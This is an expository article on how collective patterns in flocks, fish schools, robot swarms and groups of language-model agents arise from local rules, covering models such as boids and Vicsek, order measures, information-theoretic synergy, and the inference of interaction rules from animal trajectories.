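# Explaining collective patterns from individual behaviour, in swarms and in AI systems

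## How local rules can produce group patterns

Collective behaviour is coordinated activity in a group without a shared plan or a leader. Schools of fish turn together, ants settle on one trail between nest and food, and people walking in opposite directions down a street sort themselves into lanes. Researchers call each member of such a group an agent, whether it is an animal, a robot, a simulated particle or an AI program. An agent's local rule is how it responds to what it perceives nearby. Explaining a collective pattern from individual behaviour means showing how agents produce it by each following a local rule, without knowing the overall pattern.

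Biologists came to the subject through animal groups, physicists through phase transitions, and engineers through robot swarms, but they all face much the same puzzle. In *Collective information processing and pattern formation in swarms, flocks and crowds*, Moussaid, Garnier and colleagues (2010) describe it as a gap between two levels of observation. Seen from outside, the group has a robust and often efficient order, while a fish or a pedestrian inside it has only partial information about its immediate surroundings. Two simulations, one by a computer animator and one by a group of physicists, show how little it can take for individuals with such limited information to produce order in the group.

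### Boids

In the 1980s an animator who wanted a flock of birds on screen had to script a path for every bird. This was tedious, it was hard to keep the birds from colliding, and a change to the flock's course meant redoing all the paths. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wrote a program for a single bird instead and ran many copies of it together. He called the simulated birds boids. Each boid steers by three rules, which most people now know as separation, alignment and cohesion. Reynolds had other names for them and put them in order of priority:

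1. Separation ("collision avoidance"): steer away from flockmates that are too close.
2. Alignment ("velocity matching"): match the heading and speed of nearby flockmates.
3. Cohesion ("flock centering"): steer towards the middle of the nearby flockmates.

"Nearby" means inside a sphere around the boid, with closer flockmates counting for more. Each rule produces a requested acceleration, and the boid's total acceleration has a fixed limit. Reynolds first used a weighted average of the requests, which worked "pretty well" until two urgent requests in opposite directions cancelled out and the boid kept flying straight toward an obstacle. The program therefore adds the requests in order of priority until the total reaches the limit.

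The cohesion rule, which steers each boid towards the middle of its neighbours, shows how a local rule can produce a group property. A boid deep inside the flock has neighbours on all sides, so their middle is close to its own position and the rule hardly moves it. At the edge, all of a boid's neighbours are on one side, so the rule pulls it inwards and the flock keeps a boundary, even though the program doesn't specify one.

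The three rules don't designate a leader either. Reynolds pointed out that simpler schemes, in which every bird follows a designated leader or heads for a central point, cannot reproduce a flock that splits to pass an obstacle and joins up again. Boids can do this because a boid that stays with its near neighbours is unaffected when the rest of the flock turns away. In an earlier version of his program, each boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, and a scattered flock collapsed towards that point all at once. The short range of perception therefore helps make the motion look like flocking.

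Aoki (1982), in *A Simulation Study on the Schooling Mechanism in Fish*, gave simulated fish three responses to their neighbours (approach, avoidance and parallel orientation). The school moved as a unit, although it had no consistent leader and no fish knew what the whole school was doing. In 1987, Reynolds added geometric flight, obstacles and an animation that people recognised at once as a flock. He acknowledged that recognition is a loose test, and wrote that the validity of the simulations was hard to measure objectively. He also thought the model suited schools and herds better than flocks, since birds can see a long way. A turn can cross a real flock three times as fast as the birds' measured reaction times imply, perhaps because birds see the turn coming and time their own to meet it.

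### The Vicsek model

A boid has a good many settings, and with so many it is hard to say which of them the pattern depends on. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, cut the flock down to alignment alone. Their agents are points on a flat square whose opposite edges join, so that an agent leaving on the right comes back on the left. All agents move at the same constant speed $v$. At each time step, every agent at once does the following:

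1. It takes the average heading of all agents within a radius $r$, itself included.
2. It adds a random angle, drawn with equal probability from anywhere between $-\eta/2$ and $+\eta/2$, where $\eta$ is the noise level.
3. It adopts the result as its new heading and carries on at speed $v$.

In symbols, for agent $i$ with heading $\theta_i$, position $\mathbf{x}_i$ and velocity $\mathbf{v}_i$,

$$\theta_i(t+1) = \langle \theta(t) \rangle_r + \Delta\theta_i, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i(t+1) = \mathbf{x}_i(t) + \mathbf{v}_i(t)\,\Delta t .$$

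The angle brackets stand for an average direction. Headings of 350 and 10 degrees both point close to zero, but their ordinary average is 180, the opposite direction. To avoid this, the model treats each heading as an arrow of length one, adds the arrows, and takes the direction of the sum.

The same sum gives a measure of order. Polarisation is the length of the average heading arrow:

$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i\right| .$$

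This measure of alignment is 1 when all $N$ agents head the same way and 0 when their headings cancel. A number that summarises the state of a whole group is called an order parameter. In their review *Collective motion*, Vicsek and Zafeiris (2010) call this one the most natural choice for moving groups, though not the only one.

As an example of one step, suppose three agents are all within range of each other and heading at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. As arrows, these headings are (1, 0), (0.87, 0.50) and (0, 1). They add up to (1.87, 1.50), an arrow of length 2.39, and dividing that length by three gives a polarisation of 0.80. The sum points at 38.8 degrees, whereas the plain average of the three angles is 40. All three agents have the same neighbours, so without noise they all turn to 38.8 degrees and polarisation rises to 1 in a single step. With a noise level of 60 degrees, each agent adds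 its own random angle between −30 and +30 degrees, so the new headings can fall anywhere between 8.8 and 68.8 degrees.

In larger groups, no agent is in range of all the others, and the outcome is no longer obvious. Vicsek and colleagues ran 300 agents in boxes of different sizes, with each agent moving 0.03 of the interaction radius per step. When density and noise were both low, clusters formed and travelled in different directions. When density was higher and noise much higher, the agents moved almost at random. When density was high and noise was low, all the agents ended up travelling in the same direction, although the rule favours no particular direction. In further runs at a fixed density, polarisation rose from near zero to near one as they lowered the noise.

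Vicsek and colleagues concluded that the change from disorder to order is continuous, meaning that polarisation rises smoothly from zero at a critical noise level instead of jumping. Physicists have argued about this since. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reports that the change stays continuous in simulations of up to 131,044 agents moving at low speed. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* attributes the kind of transition to how noise enters the rule. A later *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition"* identified a gap in the rule. If the headings within range cancel exactly, their average has no direction, so the rule doesn't specify a new heading. The *Comment* calls this fairly likely, but exact cancellation has essentially no chance of happening when headings are drawn from a continuous range, and keeping the old heading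 is enough to fix the problem.

### A group that depends on its past

Vicsek's rule contains no attraction, so his agents stay together only because the box keeps them in. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, restored attraction and repulsion by surrounding each agent with three zones in three-dimensional space. An agent turns away from any neighbours in the innermost zone and ignores all others. If that zone is empty, it aligns with neighbours in the middle zone and heads towards those in the outer one, giving both tendencies equal weight if both zones are occupied. It cannot see into a cone behind it, and it makes small random errors. By changing only the widths of the zones, Couzin and colleagues produced a swarm (a cohesive cluster with no common heading), a mill (everyone circling an empty centre) and two parallel states,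 one loose and one rigid. Polarisation is low in both the swarm and the mill, so they needed a measure of rotation to tell the two apart. They then widened the alignment zone gradually. With its outer radius near 1, in units of the repulsion radius, the group was a swarm; towards 1.5 it became a mill, and past 2.5 a parallel group. When they narrowed the zone again, the group stayed parallel until the radius fell below 1.5, then broke up into a swarm without forming a mill. Between 1.5 and 2.5, the same rule supports either a mill or a parallel group, depending on what the group was doing before, although no agent stores any record of it. Couzin (2009) states the general principle that several stable collective states can coexist for exactly the same individual interactions.

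### Why adding up individuals fails

Studying one agent alone and multiplying its behaviour by the number of agents does not predict how a group moves under the Vicsek rule. An agent with no neighbours in range averages only its own heading, so only noise changes its course and it wanders. Three hundred agents wandering in this way have no common direction, but the same three hundred in a small box with little noise move in one direction. For Vicsek and Zafeiris, the main feature of collective behaviour is that a unit acts entirely differently in a group from the way it would act alone.

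Studying agents in small groups reduces the problem with this shortcut but doesn't remove it. Suppose the earlier three agents, at 0, 30 and 90 degrees, are joined by a fourth heading at 180, which is in range only of the agent at 90. That agent now averages four headings and turns to 60 degrees instead of 38.8, the newcomer turns to 135, and the other two turn to 38.8 as before. At the next step, if the neighbourhoods stay the same and there is no noise, those two turn to about 45.8 degrees. The newcomer has changed their headings without coming into range of them. Each agent's output is part of its neighbours' next input, so its effect on the group depends on who is next to whom and on what they are all doing at the time.

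Local responses also produce group patterns in human crowds. Moussaid and colleagues describe Stanley Milgram's experiment on the streets of New York, in which stooges stared at a point and passers-by followed their gaze. One person staring drew the gaze of 40 per cent of passers-by, five drew 80 per cent and fifteen drew 90 per cent. Someone who tested only a single starer and assumed that the 40 per cent was fixed would badly underestimate the response to a larger group. Each passer-by who looks up makes the next one more likely to do so. The crowd stops growing because people lose interest and walk on, and its size depends on the balance between these two effects.

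### Predicting, recovering and designing

Three separate problems link a local rule to a group pattern, and they call for different work.

To predict a group's behaviour, researchers start from a known individual rule and work out what the group will do. They usually run a simulation, but mathematics sometimes gives a shorter route, for instance by treating every agent as if it responded to the group's average. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Modeling collective behavior* notes that most models of collective dynamics have worked in this direction, from interactions between individuals to properties of the group.

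In recovery, an observer starts with an existing group, such as a school of fish on film, and tries to infer from its members' movements what rule they follow, though more than one rule may fit.

Designers start from a desired pattern and look for a rule that will produce it. Swarm roboticists face this problem routinely. In *Space-Time Continuous Models of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Hamann (2008) explains that it is hard because programmers write the code for one robot, but nobody can anticipate the effects of the many encounters between robots, and the swarm often behaves contrary to the programmers' intuition. Programmers can look for a rule by trial and error, or have a computer search for one through simulated evolution or training.

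The word "inverse" can cause some confusion because writers use it for both recovery and design. In *Macro-Programming Multi-Agent Systems*, Casadei (2026) uses it for the engineering problem of getting from a goal for the whole system to programs for its parts. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) uses it for evolving simulated agents until they generate a given large-scale pattern. If that pattern comes from a real society, the search looks like recovery, but it finds a rule that can produce the pattern, which may not be the rule real people follow. A rule that works is enough for a designer, but a biologist also needs to know whether the organisms actually follow it.

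### What counts as an explanation

The most quoted standard in this area comes from social science. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, asks of any large-scale regularity how the local interactions of many different, self-directed agents could generate it. The way to answer is to place such agents in a simulated environment, give them simple local rules, and see whether the regularity appears. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", or in logical notation

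$$\forall x\,(\neg Gx \supset \neg Ex),$$

which reads: for every regularity $x$, if nobody has generated $x$ from individual rules, nobody has explained how $x$ comes about.

The standard is narrower than the slogan suggests, because it concerns only how a pattern forms. Epstein grants that proving an arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one in it gains by changing course alone, may well explain why it lasts. The standard also doesn't make the group mysterious. Every run of a simulation is a chain of deductions from the rules and the starting conditions, so the pattern follows strictly from what the individuals do, even where adding up their behaviour gives the wrong answer.

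On Epstein's account, growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it but yields only a candidate explanation, possibly a poor one. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip, although no real fern grows that way. If two sets of rules generate the pattern equally well, Epstein says the researcher should study the individuals, in the psychology laboratory if necessary, to find out which rules people really follow.

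A simulation that fails to produce a pattern can also be informative. Epstein describes a simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona until they vanished around 1300. He and his colleagues reconstructed rainfall, soil and crop potential year by year and gave simulated households rules that depended only on the environment. The simulated population fell steeply around 1300 but did not disappear. Epstein takes this as a sign that something besides subsistence, perhaps institutions or culture, helped to drive the real people out. That is a reasonable reading, but the result is evidence only against the environmental rules the team tried, and other environmental rules might still account for the disappearance.

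So a claim to have explained a flock may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

Saying that a local rule explains a group pattern may mean that the rule can produce the pattern. Researchers can settle this by simulating the rule, and the rules of boids, the Vicsek model and the zone model all produce groups that travel in a common direction.

Explaining a group pattern by a local rule may mean claiming that the animals, robots or programs actually use that rule. Simulations alone can't establish this, because different rules can produce the same pattern. Vicsek's agents are not attracted to one another; Reynolds's weigh a neighbour by the inverse square of its distance; Couzin's treat all neighbours within a zone alike. A film of a well-aligned group is compatible with all three models. Choosing between them requires measuring or manipulating individuals, as experimenters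 have done with marching locusts.

Or it may mean that the account holds in other groups, of a different size, species or setting. This needs checking even within a single model. Couzin and colleagues found their four states at every group size they analysed, between 10 and 100 agents, but mills formed over a narrower range of settings in the smaller groups. This claim is in some tension with the claim about which rule the individuals use. Vicsek and Zafeiris note that in equilibrium physics the main features of a phase transition are insensitive to the details of how the particles interact, and they suspect that moving groups obey similarly general laws. If they are right, a pattern seen in one group should be easier to predict in the next, but it would contain little information about the rule behind it.

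### When nobody writes the rule

Reynolds and Vicsek wrote explicit rules for their agents. In many current AI systems, agents learn their local rules through training, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step, an agent's policy, usually a neural network, maps its observation, the information available to it at that moment, to an action. The designers supply a reward, a number that scores the results, such as a point for reaching food and a penalty for a collision. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward the agent receives over time. Many methods also train a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation, and compare each action's result with that estimate. After training, the agent can act using the policy alone.

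A trained policy is a local rule, but it is made up of thousands or millions of numbers. The designers chose the reward, yet they may be unable to state the rule even though they can inspect every number in the network. They have dealt with the design problem and still face the recovery problem. Interpretability researchers study how a trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs.

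## Stating and measuring the pattern to be explained

A researcher looking for the rule behind a group pattern first has to say what the pattern is. Comparing two groups, or a real group with a simulated one, requires a number that can differ between them, which a description like "the drones flocked" doesn't provide. The choice of number depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

### What people ask about a swarm

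Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, put this question to 26 people with at least a year's experience of swarm robotics, about three-quarters of them academics and the rest from industry. In an online questionnaire, the participants read about a swarm of drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario the swarm suddenly stops on its way, and in the other it fails to find all the casualties. The participants wrote down what they thought had gone wrong and what they would ask in order to find out. The researchers sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each came up:

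| Category | Explanations | Questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | What share of the robots agree? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Is the route free of collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How well synchronised are the robots? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why does this cluster have this task? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | Who chose the swarm's size, and how? |

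Consensus ranked first in both counts. One participant wanted to know whether the swarm had a dominant decision, how dominant it was and how it would evolve. Nobody can determine this from a single robot's log. Other participants asked why one cluster of robots was better for a task than another. To answer that, an explainer needs a measure on which the two clusters differ.

The counts show what came to mind when 26 experts imagined a failure, but they don't show which explanations would help an operator in a real one. The participants doubted that more explanation is always better. One warned that irrelevant information multiplies as agents are added, and another wanted a summary of the swarm's decision instead of an account from every robot. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) adds that explanations alone may not reveal distributed coordination or emergent behaviour, and recommends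 linking them to records of data, model versions and events.

### What the usual measures miss

Polarisation is the usual starting point, but a value near 0 is ambiguous. *Milling and meandering* (2018) points out that average velocity can be zero both when agents move at random and when they rotate in an orderly swirl.

A measure of rotation, like the one Couzin and colleagues used, separates the two. To compute it, draw an arrow of length one from the group's centre towards each agent, $\hat{\mathbf r}_i$, and another along the agent's heading, $\hat{\mathbf v}_i$. The rotation score is

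$$M = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{\mathbf r}_i \times \hat{\mathbf v}_i\right| .$$

On a flat surface, the product for each agent is the sine of the angle between its two arrows. It is +1 if the agent circles anticlockwise, −1 if it circles clockwise and 0 if it heads straight towards or away from the centre. A perfect mill therefore has a rotation score of 1 and a polarisation of 0. *Collective dynamics of densely confined active polar disks* (2024) reports a mill with a rotation of 0.974 and a polarisation of 0.041 in simulations of disks packed into a round enclosure. Some of its other runs gave middling values, about 0.75 and 0.39, because the outer disks were milling while the inner ones mostly turned in place, a division that an average over the whole group doesn't show.

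Rotation also fails to detect a double mill, in which half the agents circle one way and half the other, because their contributions cancel. *Analyzing Collective Motion with Machine Learning and Topology* (2019) therefore lists among the usual measures an absolute version, which drops the sign of each agent's contribution before averaging. This version detects the double mill, but agents with random headings score about 0.64 instead of zero, because that is the average absolute value of a sine.

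None of these numbers describes how closely the agents keep together. For that, researchers often use the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour,

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j\neq i}\left|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j\right| .$$

Twenty agents in one tight cluster can have the same $D$ as twenty agents scattered across a field in ten tight pairs. Counting clusters distinguishes the two cases. Two agents are linked if they are closer than some chosen distance, and each connected group counts as one cluster. The count depends on the distance chosen, and a single straggler between two clusters can merge them into one. Agents that are close together also may not perceive each other. Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Swarm Control*, give an example of three robots that are all within sensing range, but only one has another in its field of view.

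In Vega and colleagues' study, each robot follows a single rule: turn one way if another robot is in view, and the other way if not. By varying settings such as the number of robots, their speed and their field of view, they found six group behaviours, including a steady mill, a pulsing mill, an ellipse and a break-up into separate groups. To tell a mill from an ellipse, they measured how far the farthest and nearest robots were from the centre, then divided the difference by the nearer distance, so that a perfect circle scores 0. They chose the cut-off values "rather subjectively", by how the groups looked. That is hard to avoid, but it means that any claim about when this rule produces a mill depends partly on the chosen cut-off. Reporting the score itself, or testing whether the conclusion still holds with other cut-offs, makes the claim easier to check.

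### How chance imitates order

Agents that ignore one another also get scores above zero. Suppose five agents on a ring each go left or right on the toss of a coin. Count left as −1 and right as +1, take the average and ignore its sign, so that 1 means everyone goes the same way. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, 2 have all five agents agreeing (a score of 1), 10 have four agreeing (0.6) and 20 have three agreeing (0.2). The expected score is 0.375. For any odd number of agents $N$ it is

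$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\binom{N-1}{(N-1)/2},$$

which gives 0.136 for 35 agents. A researcher who compared the raw scores would conclude that small groups are almost three times as orderly as large ones, when no agent in either is responding to any other. The same happens on a flat surface, where random headings give a polarisation of roughly $0.89/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.28 for ten agents and 0.05 for three hundred. Differences that come only from the number of agents are called finite-size effects, and they later prompted a reanalysis of data on marching locusts.

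Subtracting the expected score doesn't fully solve the problem, because the spread of scores also changes with group size. A score of 0.6 or more occurs by chance in three out of eight groups of five, but in only about one in 2,000 groups of 35. *Discovering mesoscopic descriptions of collective movement with neural stochastic modelling* (2023) treats these fluctuations as part of what a model must describe, since individual variation can noticeably shift the average in a small group.

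A better baseline is a distribution of scores from agents that do not interact. The researcher repeatedly simulates the same number of agents with the same speeds, turning habits and surroundings, but with no response to one another. The real group's score counts as evidence of interaction only if few of the simulated groups score as high. *Assessing biological models using topological data analysis* (2018) takes a similar approach with aphids, comparing experimental data with 100 runs of an interactive model and 100 of a control model.

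If there is no good model of a lone agent, researchers can build a baseline from the recordings by shifting each agent's track in time by a different amount. This preserves each agent's habits but removes its timing relative to the others. Either kind of baseline can make a shared outside influence look like interaction. Agents that all follow the same wall will line up without interacting, but a baseline simulated in empty space would not reproduce that alignment, so it would be wrongly attributed to interaction. Time-shifted tracks keep the effect of the wall, but if a sudden noise made every animal turn at once, the shifted tracks would no longer turn together, and the original turn would look like coordination.

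### Measures that fail on other behaviours

Engineers often want a computer to judge whether two swarms are doing the same thing, for instance when it searches for a rule that imitates a demonstration. They usually describe each swarm by a list of features and compute how similar the lists are. In *How Swarms Differ*, Jesus and Kuckling (2026) tested whether lists designed for one kind of behaviour work on others. They simulated six behaviours: boids, Vicsek flocking, aggregation (agents gather), dispersion (agents spread out) and two kinds of random walk. They ran each one 50 times in each of three settings, with 30 or 40 agents. They combined each of four feature lists from earlier work with four measures of similarity.

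A similarity measure should give two kinds of flocking a higher score than aggregation (gathering) and dispersion (spreading out). Standard cosine similarity did not do this when applied to eight group-level features, including local density and nearest-neighbour distance. It gave aggregation and dispersion 0.86 and the two kinds of flocking 0.83, where 1 means identical. A measure designed for swarms, which counts how often agents are in each of a set of coarse states, did much better with the same features. But when applied to the agents' positions and velocities instead, it also gave aggregation and dispersion a higher score than the two kinds of flocking.

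Jesus and Kuckling also trained a classifier to identify the behaviour from half a second of movement. Its accuracy on new samples ranged from 34.5 to 49.4 per cent, depending on the feature list. Guessing among the six behaviours would give about 17 per cent, so the features carry some information. The classifier often confused boids with Vicsek flocking, which is understandable, but it also mixed up aggregation and dispersion. Longer clips might reduce those errors. The problem with the similarity scores is more serious, as Jesus and Kuckling conclude that they depend at least as much on the measure as on the behaviours. So when a measure indicates that a simulated swarm matches a real one, it is worth checking that the same measure can tell apart two swarms that plainly differ.

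### Information that no member has alone

Each of the measures so far requires someone to decide in advance what counts as order. A more general test, from information theory, is whether the members together carry information that none of them carries alone.

Suppose two agents each choose left or right by a coin toss, and the group succeeds only if they choose differently. Knowing one agent's choice does not help to predict success, but knowing both settles it. Information that is available only from the parts together is called synergy. If the two agents always made the same choice and success depended on that choice, either agent would be enough, and the information would be redundant. Information that only one agent carries is unique. The total splits accordingly:

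$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Redundant}+\text{Unique}_1+\text{Unique}_2+\text{Synergy},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing some quantities (here the agents' states $X_1$ and $X_2$) reduces uncertainty about another (the outcome $Y$).

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy about task-relevant outcomes as a necessary condition for calling a system's behaviour emergent. Their case for it is that researchers now use the word too loosely for anyone to dispute a claim, whereas a measured quantity can turn out to be zero. To apply the idea to a group changing over time, they use time-delayed mutual information, which measures how well the present predicts the future. One of their tests takes a group-level number $V$, such as the group's total error, and computes

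$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{N} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

A positive $\Psi$ means that the group's present state predicts its next one better than the members' separate predictions added together. Redundancy lowers the score because the sum counts shared information once for each member that carries it. If ten agents all carry the same one bit about the future, $\Psi$ can fall to −9 even if the group-level number predicts that bit perfectly. A negative score therefore does not rule out synergy.

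The split also has four unknown parts but only three measurable quantities, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the requirements behind the rival definitions are incompatible and that no definition is best everywhere. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, found that noise can also distort comparisons between systems. In their simplest example, two sources determine a target in a fixed way and only the noise changes. Synergy makes up 56 per cent of the information at the lowest noise level but only 26 per cent at the highest. They therefore generate many random systems with the same total information and report where the real one ranks among them. A ranking is also more informative than a finding of synergy alone, because synergy tends to dominate in large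 complex systems anyway, according to *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026).

### Ten language models guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these tests to groups of ten agents, each a program run by OpenAI's large language model GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the group's size. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reason identically, they name the same number, and the total is always a multiple of ten. They then swing between too high and too low, and can't hit a target such as 137 unless some of them guess differently from the others.

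Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received plain instructions. In the second, each agent was given a persona with a name, job and character. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to consider what the others might guess. Riedl measured how far each guess lay from an equal share of the target, used the group's total error as $V$, and compared the scores with those from shuffled records. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles. The other rearranges blocks of rounds to disrupt coordination over time.

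The clearest difference came from the instruction to think about others. With that instruction, the current guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error well above the shuffled baseline, which they did not do in the other two conditions. But adding the third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction, so Riedl attributes the stability to alignment between pairs. The instruction also didn't make the groups win significantly more often.

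The evidence for synergy is less consistent. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the $\Psi$ test at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. Pooling all the groups gave a highly significant result, but a few extreme cases can sway the pooling method Riedl used. A separate check found that scores tended to exceed the shuffled baseline in all three conditions, though only narrowly for the groups told to think about others. More groups, 32 per cent, passed a test for synergy between pairs of agents.

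The result depended on the choice of baseline. In one version of the pair test, which sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, Riedl removed steady trends over time and found synergy in the plain and persona groups but not in the groups told to think about others. When he replaced that correction with a baseline of simulated agents that each narrow down the range without coordinating, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy. Riedl prefers the second baseline because it separates coordination from agents merely following the same feedback. That is a good reason, but the finding needs repeating before anyone builds on it, because it reversed when the correction changed.

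Groups high in both synergy and redundancy did better, although neither predicted success by itself. This fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different roles. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three performed about as well as GPT-4.1 and showed signs of synergy on most tests, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, won at most 14 per cent of its games. He says the study is limited by its reliance on a single task and by the difficulty of estimating information from short records.

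### What a synergy score leaves open

Even a reliable score would not identify what the agents are doing. In *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, Pérez-Reche (2026) argues that neither a statistical dependence among many parts nor a striking collective behaviour identifies the mechanism behind it. The parts may be interacting in groups, interacting only in pairs, or responding to a shared influence that the observer has left out. If the observer records at too coarse a time scale, a series of pairwise contacts can look like one group interaction.

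In *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) describe three agents that each choose left or right, with every pair trying to differ. With only two options, at least two agents must match, so the pairs can never all succeed. If the six arrangements in which the agents don't all match are equally likely, the total dependence among the three choices is 0.415 bits, but the dependence within each pair, measured separately, adds up to only 0.245 bits. The rest appears only when all three choices are considered together, even though the agents' rules involve only pairs.

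The objection applies directly to the guessing game, in which every agent receives the same feedback and never observes another agent. The agents do influence one another, because the feedback depends on everyone's guesses, but a synergy score doesn't distinguish an agent that models its partners from one that only reacts to "too high". Riedl's randomly assigned prompts show that changing the instructions changes the group's dynamics, but they don't show what rule the agents adopt in response.

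Rosas and colleagues reply that the two approaches answer different questions, one about how a system is built and the other about what it does, and that a full account needs both. Some evidence suggests that the score can also help show how a system is built. In models of contagion where some infections require several group members acting together, *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) finds that average synergy peaks at the size of group actually involved. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) finds that the amount of synergy does not simply rise with the strength of the group effect. Both results come from models whose possible mechanisms the researchers knew beforehand. Pérez-Reche concludes that when a group's rules are unknown, researchers need to supplement observation with further assumptions, finely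 timed records or interventions. In the guessing game, an experimenter could intervene by fixing one agent's guess for several rounds and recording how the others' guesses change.

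## Recovering the local rules from observed movement

When the agents are programs, researchers can easily hold one agent's behaviour fixed and watch how the others respond. This is much harder with fish, so biologists often have to recover the rule from trajectories alone, which record where each animal was in each frame of a film.

### Response maps

A response map shows how an animal moves, on average, when it has a neighbour at each position around it. Herbert-Read, Perna and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring the rules of interaction of shoaling fish*, made such maps for mosquitofish, a small freshwater species. They filmed groups of two, four and eight fish in a square tank, with 12 five-minute trials for each group size. Their procedure was as follows:

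1. Track the position of every fish in every frame, at 15 frames per second.
2. Pick one fish as the focal animal and calculate its speed and heading from its last movement.
3. Express each neighbour's position relative to the focal fish, as a distance $r$ and an angle $\vartheta$ from its heading.
4. Record the focal fish's acceleration (its change of speed) and its turning (its change of heading).
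5. Do this for every fish and every frame, group the records by the neighbour's position, and average each group.

For acceleration, the value at each position on the map is

$$\bar a(r,\vartheta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}a_k ,$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the accelerations recorded when a neighbour was there. The turning map works the same way.

For example, a mosquitofish cruises at 6.9 cm per second, or 0.46 cm per frame. Suppose it covers only 0.44 cm in the next frame while a neighbour is 3 cm ahead. Its speed has dropped by 0.3 cm per second in a fifteenth of a second, so the acceleration recorded for that neighbour position is −4.5 cm/s². A tracking error of a fifth of a millimetre would give the same number, so the method needs many records.

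Attraction and repulsion appear on the map as changes of sign. Mosquitofish slowed down when a neighbour was within about 6 cm (two body lengths) in front of them and sped up when it was that close behind, which increased the distance between them. Beyond 6 cm they did the opposite and closed the gap. They turned towards neighbours at any distance, most strongly when the neighbour was directly to one side.

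A neighbour's heading made little difference to how a fish moved, so Herbert-Read and colleagues found only weak evidence of the alignment rule that boids and Vicsek's agents follow. The groups were still aligned, and those of eight fish had an average polarisation of 0.63, about twice what random headings would give. The researchers suggest that fish line up because they follow those in front, and a fish's heading most closely matched the heading of the fish ahead about a second earlier.

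Katz, Tunstrom and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring the structure and dynamics of interactions in schooling fish*, reached similar conclusions about golden shiners. They mapped how the fish responded to each other in groups of two and three. They found that changes of speed were a dominant part of the interaction and that fish did not explicitly match each other's orientation. The same spatial structure appeared in groups of 10 and 30. But contrary to what many models assume, a fish's response to two neighbours was not simply the average of its responses to each one separately.

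How many neighbours does a fish respond to? Simple maps are a poor guide, because neighbours tend to be in similar places. A mosquitofish that turns towards its nearest neighbour will often be turning towards the second and third nearest as well. Herbert-Read and colleagues therefore modelled each response as a sum,

$$\alpha_t=F_{\text{past}}+F_{\text{wall}}+F_1+F_2+F_3+\varepsilon ,$$

with terms for the fish's own recent movements, the nearest wall, its three nearest neighbours and random variation. They fitted the wall and neighbour terms with small neural networks. In groups of four, the nearest neighbour, when 15 cm ahead, produced five times as much acceleration as the second nearest in an equivalent position.

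The researchers concluded that a mosquitofish responds only to its nearest neighbour, but their fitting procedure favoured that result. They fitted the term for the nearest neighbour first and used the other two neighbours only to explain what was left over, so any effect that the neighbours shared was attributed to the nearest.

### Starlings and their nearest neighbours

Researchers have also inferred interactions from animals' positions, without measuring their responses. Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2007), in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, photographed starlings above Rome's Termini railway station and reconstructed the birds' positions in three dimensions. They analysed ten flocking events of up to 2,600 birds each.

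For each bird, the team measured the direction of its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. Nearest neighbours were rarely straight ahead or behind, whereas distant birds were spread evenly in all directions. The team scored this unevenness for each rank of neighbour, on a scale where one third means no preferred direction. The score fell towards one third as rank increased, and they took the rank where it reached that value as the range of interaction. In one flock this was the sixth neighbour, on average 1.25 metres away.

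A single flock cannot show whether the range is six birds or 1.25 metres, but flocks of different densities can. The average distance to the nearest neighbour, $r_1$, varied from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. Because the number of birds within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance, the range in metres, $r_c$, and the range in birds, $n_c$, are related by

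$$r_c\approx r_1\,n_c^{1/3}.$$

Ballerini and colleagues found that each starling interacted with about six or seven others, and that this number had no significant relationship to the flock's density. They call this a topological interaction, as opposed to a metric one, in which a bird interacts with every other bird within a fixed distance. If the interaction were metric, each starling would have had about ten times as many partners in the densest flock as in the sparsest.

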